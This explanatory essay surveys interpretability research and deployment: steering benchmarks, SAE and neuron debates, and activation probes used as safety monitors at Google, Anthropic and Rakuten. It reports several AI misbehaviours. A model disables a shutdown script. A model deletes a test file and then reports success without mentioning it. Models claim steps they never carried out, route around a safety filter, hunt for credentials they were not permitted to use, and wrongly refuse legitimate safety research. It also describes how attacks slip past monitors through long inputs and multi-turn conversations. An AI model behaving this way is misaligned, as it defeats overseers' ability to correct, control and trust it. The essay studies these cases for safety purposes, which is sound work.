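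Prompting is an even simpler alternative than probing. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with steering, fine-tuning and other methods on 500 concepts, using the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they gave the model everyday instructions and tried to get it to include the concept in its answers.

Another AI model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge gets 0.

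They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table shows some of the average results.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small number of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from average activations with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
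| SAE | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with labelled examples | Uses the feature that best separates the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Learns a weight for each activation | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the model. Changing activations worked less well partly because it affects more than the intended concept. The larger the change, the worse the model followed its instructions.

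In detection, by contrast, two simple methods that use activations did slightly better than prompting. The SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers chose its feature using labelled examples instead of relying on the feature's automatically generated label. Wu and colleagues accept that SAEs did badly partly because such labels are often shallow. But even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test can't have been very hard. Choosing features with labelled examples also didn't improve steering, where the score fell slightly.

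Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the best matches, dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to the LoRA result but did worse than prompting.

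This shows that the original benchmark underrated SAEs, but not that they can steer a model towards any concept a user might want, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that already matched a tag well. Their method also needs labelled data, which SAEs are meant to work without, and someone who has such data can fine-tune the model instead.

The two researchers suggest that comparisons with prompting may be unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare techniques for changing activations. But a product team that wants its assistant to stay on one subject can write a prompt, and it has no reason to discount the method that works best.

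Prompting has limits, though. Telling a model that it isn't being tested may only make it more suspicious, so a tester who wants to suppress that suspicion has good reason to try steering. Anthropic's researchers did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering method that worked best simply used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it.

### Why did the comparisons come so late?

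Orgad and colleagues divide the barriers to practical impact into incentives, methods and deployment.

Critics of the field's incentives focus mostly on publishing. A paper can get accepted because its method is new, even if it doesn't show that anyone could use it. If researchers do show a use, reviewers may dismiss the work as "merely engineering". In mainstream machine learning, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark, but interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, and researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods.

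These incentives make it risky for a researcher's career to test a tool against a prompt. A researcher with six months could develop a new type of SAE that reconstructs activations slightly better than the last one, and could likely publish it whether or not anybody needs better reconstructions. Comparing SAEs with prompting would be more useful to practitioners, but it could take just as long and end with the conclusion that people should write a prompt.

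The evidence for this explanation is thin. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. The share would probably be higher at an ordinary conference, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on the subject. But the figure doesn't show why the reviewers thought so. Orgad and colleagues also cite a study of how other researchers use interpretability papers. In most citations, the researchers didn't credit the papers with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

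Google DeepMind's experience suggests that publication rewards can't be the whole explanation. Its researchers work for a company with practical uses for their results, yet they spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it learned little about whether SAEs were useful from the first six months of this work. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful, so the researchers couldn't tell whether reducing it was bringing them closer to a useful tool. They didn't think their later negative results would make a good paper, and published them as an informal post.

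Problems with research methods make it harder to trust that a finding will carry over to real products. Researchers often study small models and simple tasks. Many analyse how a model predicts a single next word, whereas a chatbot produces hundreds. They also tend not to check a finding on other models or datasets.

The deployment barriers mostly affect product teams. Interpretability methods require specialised software, a good understanding of what happens inside a model, and access to its internals, which teams renting a model lack. Alignment staff at an AI developer have all three, so if they don't use a tool, it's probably because it doesn't work well enough.

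### Trying the simplest method first

After its work on SAEs, the DeepMind team adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers start from a long-term goal and choose a *proxy task*, something they can measure today that should track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail.

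The team used this approach to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without using any tool that looks at activations.

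In this experiment, clearer instructions were enough to change the model's behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that confusion was the only cause, since a model that resisted for some other reason might also obey a more explicit order. But the simpler method produced a specific explanation and a way to test it, and a more elaborate tool would have had to improve on that to be worth the effort.

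Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model. Linear probes and simple steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This makes sense, because a probe is trained directly on labelled examples of the concept.

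In many deployment settings, a company already knows which concept it wants to detect. It may want to know whether a request is about building a weapon, or whether the model has recognised a test. It can usually collect examples of the concept and train a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a better chance of helping with problems that nobody has thought to collect examples of, but it is also hardest to measure whether a tool has helped with those problems.

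Proxy tasks can mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark but miss every lie that the model planned more carefully.

### The case for exploratory research

Some researchers worry that this emphasis on usefulness will discourage work whose value nobody can predict. Orgad and colleagues discuss David Bau's essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, which argues that we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful results. They don't disagree, and their own examples include two projects that support Bau and didn't have to beat a baseline at the time. A 2021 study of how models store information didn't recommend any particular action, but other researchers later built on it to develop ways of editing facts in a model. Research on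 how models pick up patterns from their input influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of model.

Successful exploratory projects are easy to find in hindsight, but we can't infer from them how many others led nowhere. It is harder to decide how long a researcher should continue without any sign of practical value. The DeepMind team aims for about two weeks, then looks for an objective test of what it has found. It advises against extending the period more than once.

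Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character. This led to the testable idea that strengthening the pattern might make the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they found the pattern.

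Google DeepMind regards Lindsey's team as unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could repeat its success. The team can study new models before almost anyone else and see private training data, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looks. A university group working on an old public model doesn't have that advantage.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), an online critique, makes a stronger objection, that researchers can't pursue understanding and a measurable target together because the target ends up taking priority. The shutdown investigation partly fits this account, since the researchers stopped once a prompt had worked. Whether they stopped too early depends on what they wanted. They had a good enough answer about one model's behaviour but had learned little about how it weighs conflicting instructions, knowledge that might have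 helped with the next model.

### Where the methods stand in late 2026

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats the pragmatic approach as one of six directions in the field, alongside the older ambition of understanding a model completely. The survey leaves open whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that ordinary testing handles badly. (Barez also co-wrote the paper on actionability, so the two aren't fully independent.)

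It also lists several known faults of SAEs. Some features never activate, and some duplicate others. A general feature can fail to activate when a more specific one takes its place. Training an SAE twice from different random starting points can also produce different features. This would be awkward in a deployment decision, because a second team might not be able to find the feature that the first team reported.

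SAEs may also be less necessary than researchers thought. Researchers built them mainly because they believed that individual *neurons*, the small units that make up a model, mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence and can study most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis.

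*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons are sparse (only a few matter at a time), predictable and easy to describe briefly. When the researchers switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of one open model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

That result came from a single model. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, explaining one of a large model's predictions would require reading far more of them than for a small model. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,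 2026), points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on the unpublished designs that AI developers use.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they tested whether neurons were useful. They chose neurons in open models and used them as detectors and to steer the models, with no extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

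For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, but the AxBench scores show that matching those methods is easier than beating a prompt. The neurons' clearest advantage is that a team could try them without first training an SAE or collecting examples. If the team already has good examples of what it wants to detect, a trained classifier is usually still the better choice.

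## What did it take to run an interpretability-based tool in a product?

Google has put trained classifiers of this kind into Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Simple probes needed little compute and did reasonably well on short requests, but they missed almost every attack hidden in a very long one. Most of the work went into catching those attacks while keeping compute use low.

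Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users can often get around the training, so companies add monitors. A second language model can read every request, but if it is as capable as the first, it could double the cost of running the product. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for any monitor to detect. A request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

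### How a probe judges a request

Gemini breaks a request into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of activations for each one. Google's probes read these lists at a single point, about halfway through the model. The simplest design, a linear probe, then takes three steps:

1. **Score each token.** The probe takes a weighted sum of the token's activations.
2. **Pool the scores.** It averages the token scores over the whole text.
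3. **Apply a threshold.** It converts the average into a number between 0 and 1 and flags the request if that number is above a chosen limit.

For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w, the pooled score is

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where w·x₁ is the weighted sum for the first token. Before the conversion, the probe also adds a constant, b. Training adjusts w and b until attacks in a set of labelled examples score close to 1 and harmless requests close to 0. Google's training set was small, with 3,175 examples.

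### Long inputs

Averaging a probe's token scores fails when a short harmful passage is part of a long text. Suppose 20 tokens of a request describe an attack and score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any request with an average above 0. In a 100-token request, the average is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the probe flags the attack. If the user pastes the same 20 tokens into 10,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe misses it.

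Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so this matters in practice. In Google's tests, the linear probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. An *attention probe*, which learns to weight some tokens more than others in the average, still missed 88%.

The obvious remedy is to train on long texts. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for so much text didn't fit in the memory of the specialised chips, so the researchers had to build a system to move data in and out during training. That would be a heavy burden for a team that wants to try many designs.

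They looked instead for a design that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. Their *MultiMax* probe replaces the average with a maximum:

score = max(v₁·yⱼ) + max(v₂·yⱼ) + … + max(v_H·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations of token j. Each of the H sets of weights, v₁ to v_H, can learn to detect a different sign of an attack, and each maximum is taken over all the tokens in the text. In the example above, with one set of weights, the score is 5 whether the request has 100 tokens or 10,000.

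A maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score, a 500-token request has a 0.05% chance of containing one, but a 900,000-token request has about a 59% chance. The MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless requests.

The researchers chose a compromise design for further tests. It takes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest. With equal weights, one accidental +5 among nine tokens at −1 averages −0.4, so the probe does not flag it, while a 20-token attack still averages 5. Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found a design similar to MultiMax, and its best probe did about as well as the one the researchers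 had designed.

### Accuracy compared with language models

To choose a threshold, the researchers had to decide how bad each kind of mistake was. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as serious as a missed attack, and 25 times as serious as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The last column of the table combines all the mistakes using these weights.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
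|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (10-token averages) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 7.0% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 2.04% |
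| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 6.7% | 2.21% |

Weighting false alarms heavily makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests, so it would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. If Google blocked everything the probe flagged, almost all the blocked requests would be harmless.

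Security professionals are especially likely to trigger a false alarm. Google's experts wrote harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The selected probe flagged fewer than half as many of these as Flash did. But when a conversation started innocently and became malicious over several turns, the probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 41 such conversations. People who adapt their requests to evade a monitor still often succeed, whether the monitor is a probe or a language model.

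Whether the probes or the language models did better overall depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes beats every language model they tested, but in their main results Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe. The claim may come from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight. They also publish results with that weighting, in which the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe's clear advantage is its cost, less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's.

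Josh Engels, one of the paper's co-authors, thinks a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification, but he lists four situations in which a probe can be better. The first is when cost and speed matter, as they do here. The others are when the model's own answers can't be trusted, when it is hard to describe in a prompt what to look for, and when the model can't report accurately how confident it is.

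### Passing the hard cases to a language model

A company doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a *two-stage classifier*, the probe checks every request and settles the clear cases. It has two thresholds: requests below the lower one go through, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to the language model. The average cost of checking a request is

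cost = probe's cost + (share passed on × language model's cost)

Suppose checking a million requests with Flash alone costs $1,000 (an invented price), and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that.

| Method | Calculation | Cost per million requests | Share of Flash's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash checks everything | | $1,000 | 1 |
| Probe passes on 8% | $0.10 + 8% × $1,000 | $80.10 | About 1/12 |
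| Probe passes on 2% | $0.10 + 2% × $1,000 | $20.10 | About 1/50 |
| Probe alone | | $0.10 | 1/10,000 |

The probe is so cheap that the total cost depends almost entirely on the share passed on. Cutting the probe's cost by 90% would save nine cents, while cutting the share from 8% to 2% would save $60.

Kramár and colleagues give two figures that seem to conflict. In the introduction, they write that a probe combined with Flash has a lower error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost, which corresponds to passing about 2% of requests to Flash. Elsewhere they report the lowest error when the probe passes on 8%, at about 1/12 of the cost. These are most likely two points on the same curve, with the combination already beating Flash at 2% and improving up to 8%. The paper doesn't say this, however, and an appendix adds to the confusion by giving the share at the 8% point as approximately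 3%. The requests passed on may also have been shorter than average and therefore cheaper to check, in which case 8% of requests could account for only 2% of the cost.

Passing more than the best share of cases to Flash makes the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. This is also why the two together can do better than either alone. But the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

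### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic started instead with a monitor that worked but was expensive to run, and reached a similar design. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, those classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new system adds about 1%. Researchers at Anthropic had found in 2025 that a classifier reusing the model's own computations and adding only one layer's worth of new ones could slightly outperform a separate classifier that added about 25% to those costs.

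*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which a linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. The probe therefore covers the model's answer as well as the request, whereas Google's paper covers only requests. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the outputs of the classifier and the probe. Like Google, Anthropic found that scores for single tokens were too erratic, so its researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens to prevent one odd token from getting a whole answer flagged.

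Comparing the system with an intermediate version shows how much compute the probe saves. The intermediate version's first stage was a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total was 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.433 units, with 77% of that used by the first stage. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, the total is about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the saving the researchers report.

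The new system also flagged fewer queries for refusal than the original classifiers, but this seems to come from better classifiers rather than the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic compares with 0.38% for the original classifiers. But the researchers also measured two newer systems without probes, which refused 0.036% and 0.038%.

The researchers also call the new system the most robust they have tested. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the intermediate version. At the intermediate version's rate, they would have found fewer than two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is little evidence of an improvement. Better evidence comes from a test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, in which combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers,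 apparently because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's.

### A deployment outside the large AI developers

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter this information out before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the companies' joint project. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability works.

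The probes read the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers users. Product teams can therefore use them even when they rent their main model and can't see its activations. But the company has to pay to run the second model, so unlike Google's probes, these aren't nearly free. Goodfire still estimates that they are 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger language models that perform about as well.

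The team trained the probes on artificial messages to protect privacy, then tested them on real ones. Probes that used SAE features generalized better to the real messages than probes on raw activations. Google DeepMind found the opposite when it compared the two on harmful requests. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including the Japanese text and the need to label individual tokens instead of whole requests.

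The probes scored 96% on a measure that combines missed items with false alarms, while the same small model scored 51% when asked to do the job. That comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples. A fairer comparison is with an even smaller language model that the team had fine-tuned on the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes because a company can add a new one for each new rule without retraining anything else. That advantage matters much less to a company that only needs to find phone numbers than to one with dozens of rules.

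### What the deployed tools share

The three deployments have much in common, even though the companies differ in size and in how much access they have to their models.

| | Google | Anthropic | Rakuten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect requests for help with cyberattacks | Detect exchanges about weapons of mass destruction | Find personal information in messages |
| Cost the probe reduces | A language model reading every request | Separate classifiers that added 23.7% to computing costs | Prompting a large language model to check each message |
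| Who looks after it | A group called Gemini Introspection | Named staff for probes, infrastructure and monitoring | Not named |
| How the companies measure errors | Missed attacks and false alarms on nine test sets | Refusals on real traffic, successful attacks in testing | Missed items and false alarms on real messages |

The existing budget for monitoring probably matters most. The company already wanted monitoring, so a product manager only had to be persuaded that a probe could do part of it for less. A fairness audit, by contrast, adds a cost that a product team may never recover.

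The companies could make that argument because they had a clear task and a measurable error rate, which let them compare a probe with the method it would replace. These conditions don't guarantee success, since Google DeepMind's SAE detectors met both and still performed worse than simpler probes. Three successes also don't show how many similar projects failed, because companies seldom publish accounts of tools they abandoned.

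A product team also needs to know a detector's error rate at the fixed threshold the product will use. Researchers often report instead how well the detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for AI agents that combined activations with other signals. One monitor scored 0.957 out of 1 on ranking, but caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On another benchmark, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave nearly 20%.

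A threshold that works at launch can also stop working later, because a probe depends on the activations of one model and developers update their models often. Someone therefore has to maintain the probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates can change a probe's false-alarm rate while its ranking score hardly moves, so a team that checks only the ranking will miss most of the failures. A simple fix is to run the probe on a trusted set of harmless requests after each update and reset the threshold to restore the intended false-alarm rate.

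## What part does interpretability play in deployment decisions today?

Anthropic now uses interpretability in the safety assessments it publishes with its models. Its researchers look inside a model to explain odd behaviour and to judge how far they can trust other tests. In 2026 this work affected how Anthropic trained at least one model, and it supported the company's judgement that some models were safe enough. But when Anthropic limited a release, it mainly cited the model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

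### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, presents the company's use of interpretability as an experiment. The researchers used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles. An *attribution graph* traces which features led to which others, and finally to the output. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe in words what another model's activations represent. Anthropic later renamed its version an *activation verbalizer*.

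In one episode, a tool returned 492, but the model reported 491. The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's. Features linked to deception became active after the model wrote the number. The error therefore probably began as a conflict between two answers rather than a plan to mislead, although the model then represented its report as misleading.

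Another investigation concerned refusals. The UK AI Security Institute had told Anthropic that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with legitimate safety research. Anthropic cut the refusal rate on a set of such requests from about 60% in those models to 14% in Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 still refused one user who asked for help making safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine safety tests. This made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story.

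Researchers found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the user's message, and they saw no further signs of concealment when it gave its reasons for refusing. They concluded that the model had sincerely mistaken the request for a harmful one. This evidence helped rule out the more worrying possibility of concealment, but Anthropic had learned of the problem from outside testers and measured its progress by counting refusals.

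Anthropic said that none of the problems in the assessment affected its decision to deploy Opus 4.6. One of the hardest questions was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have required stronger safeguards. To answer it, the company relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could replace one.

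### The 24-hour test before Mythos Preview's internal use

Interpretability staff had a more direct part in the decision to let employees use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the 24-hour review. With earlier models, employees could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code and gave only a small group access.

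Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams then ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They replayed a week of real coding requests from employees, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that define it). They also ran an automated audit, in which another AI model tests the new one in many simulated situations. A second version of the audit used steering to suppress the new model's internal signs of recognising a test.

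The team found no evidence of *coherent misaligned goals*, meaning unintended goals that a model pursues across many situations. It found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, and that the model sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

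Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later monitored use. The automated auditor was poor at imitating very long working sessions, and many of the worst actions were too rare to appear in a small sample. Because only a few people had access, the model was tried in fewer kinds of work, and a 24-hour limit encouraged them to look for blatant failures. These faults affected the steered audit as much as the ordinary one, because suppressing signs of a test doesn't help if the test never creates the situation in which the model misbehaves.

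Interpretability therefore contributed to a go/no-go decision about internal use. It's harder to say whether it could have changed that decision, because the result was favourable and Anthropic hasn't published a rule for what result would have kept the block in place.

### The deleted test file

The most detailed evidence about Mythos Preview's internals comes from investigations of particular episodes, mostly involving early versions. In one training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, and the model deleted the file containing that test instead of fixing the code.

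The model wrote in its reasoning that the ban on modifying test files didn't cover deleting one, and that this file was outdated and no longer needed. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. Someone who read only this text might have thought the model had misunderstood the instruction.

Its activations suggested that it hadn't. As the model deleted the file, a feature linked to knowingly breaking rules was active, along with features suggesting that it represented the action as possibly illegal or harmful. When the researchers applied the activation verbalizer to the text immediately after the deletion, the descriptions included worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens in the episode, though the model never wrote about grading.

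The evidence for rule-breaking is stronger than the evidence about the grader. The task's instructions had told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so it isn't surprising that the model represented a grader. The verbalizer can also invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported if it keeps appearing across many tokens, as this one did, but the SAE showed no feature for a grader. The researchers suspect that their SAE was too small to learn one. They didn't test whether the model's internal representation of a grader affected its behavior.

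Another episode shows how a feature's label could lead to the wrong conclusion. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then rewrote the script so that the user could add the setting when launching it. Features linked to evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither, and from these alone the model seemed to be hiding something it knew was wrong. But the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

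Steering experiments provided a stronger test of what a feature does. In a third episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it didn't have permission to use. A feature linked to unsafe code was active during the search. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model kept to ordinary methods. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it refused the task as unsafe. An alarm based on that feature could therefore go off both when a model is about to do something dangerous and when it is about to stop.

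### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic describes its response to such episodes mostly in general terms. It adjusted training several times with the incidents from internal use in mind, and it found no clear cover-ups by the final version of Mythos Preview. Clear cases were already very rare in earlier versions, appearing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

The company also monitored activations during training. Researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's activation was in roughly the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and helped filter out harmless ones, such as fiction about deception. People read the most worrying groups.

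In one flagged transcript, the task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature linked to guilt was active as it considered this. Rewarding this behavior could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding, but a check of the result alone would have missed the problem because the result was acceptable.

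Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but it never used the activations as a direct training signal. That seems wise, because a model penalised whenever a "deception" feature is active might learn to deceive without activating it.

Interpretability was less useful for explaining why the bad behaviour had developed. The researchers compared the model before and after the later stages of training, but struggled to link changes in behaviour to particular features. Here too, they sometimes found the cause by a simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases or commands and discovering examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

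### Does the model represent that it is in a test?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave after release. Developers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It may appear in what the model writes, but a model may also represent it internally without writing about it. Interpretability methods can look for that internal representation, which reading transcripts can't do.

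Anthropic's researchers check whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour by repeating the behavioural tests while steering the model away from that awareness. They compute the direction to suppress from the difference in the model's activations between similar prompts, some describing a test and some not. As a control, they also steer with differences between pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station."

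For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried four directions related to testing or fiction. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping people with harmful requests. The steered model still behaved better than an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed close to zero in separate tests. Results were similar for an early version of Mythos Preview, with cooperation with misuse rising while deception and power-seeking changed little.

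The rise has two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with real misuse than ordinary tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would also suspect a test when the request was real. Steering can't easily distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning tests in writing after steering, but the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness.

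It is hard to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports in the main summary of the Mythos Preview card that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of test transcripts, but the detailed results depend heavily on what counts as one transcript.

| What the researchers counted | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns by the model in the automated audit | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
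| Separate conversations in the audit | About 29% |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half |
| Single turns in real internal coding sessions | About 0.3% |

A conversation counts if even one of its turns shows awareness, so the share rises as the unit gets longer. The figure for whole investigations may also be inflated because some ended with an open discussion of the evaluation. Comparing 7.6% with 0.3% is more informative because both figures are for single turns. The difference suggests the model could often tell the audit from real work, though the real sessions also involved fewer high-stakes situations.

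These figures came from the verbalizer. The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. Since both methods were meant to detect the same thing, at least one of them is unreliable, and it's hard to know which without an independent record of what the model represented.

Later models gave more reason for concern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a new scoring method that the company used for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally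 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice.

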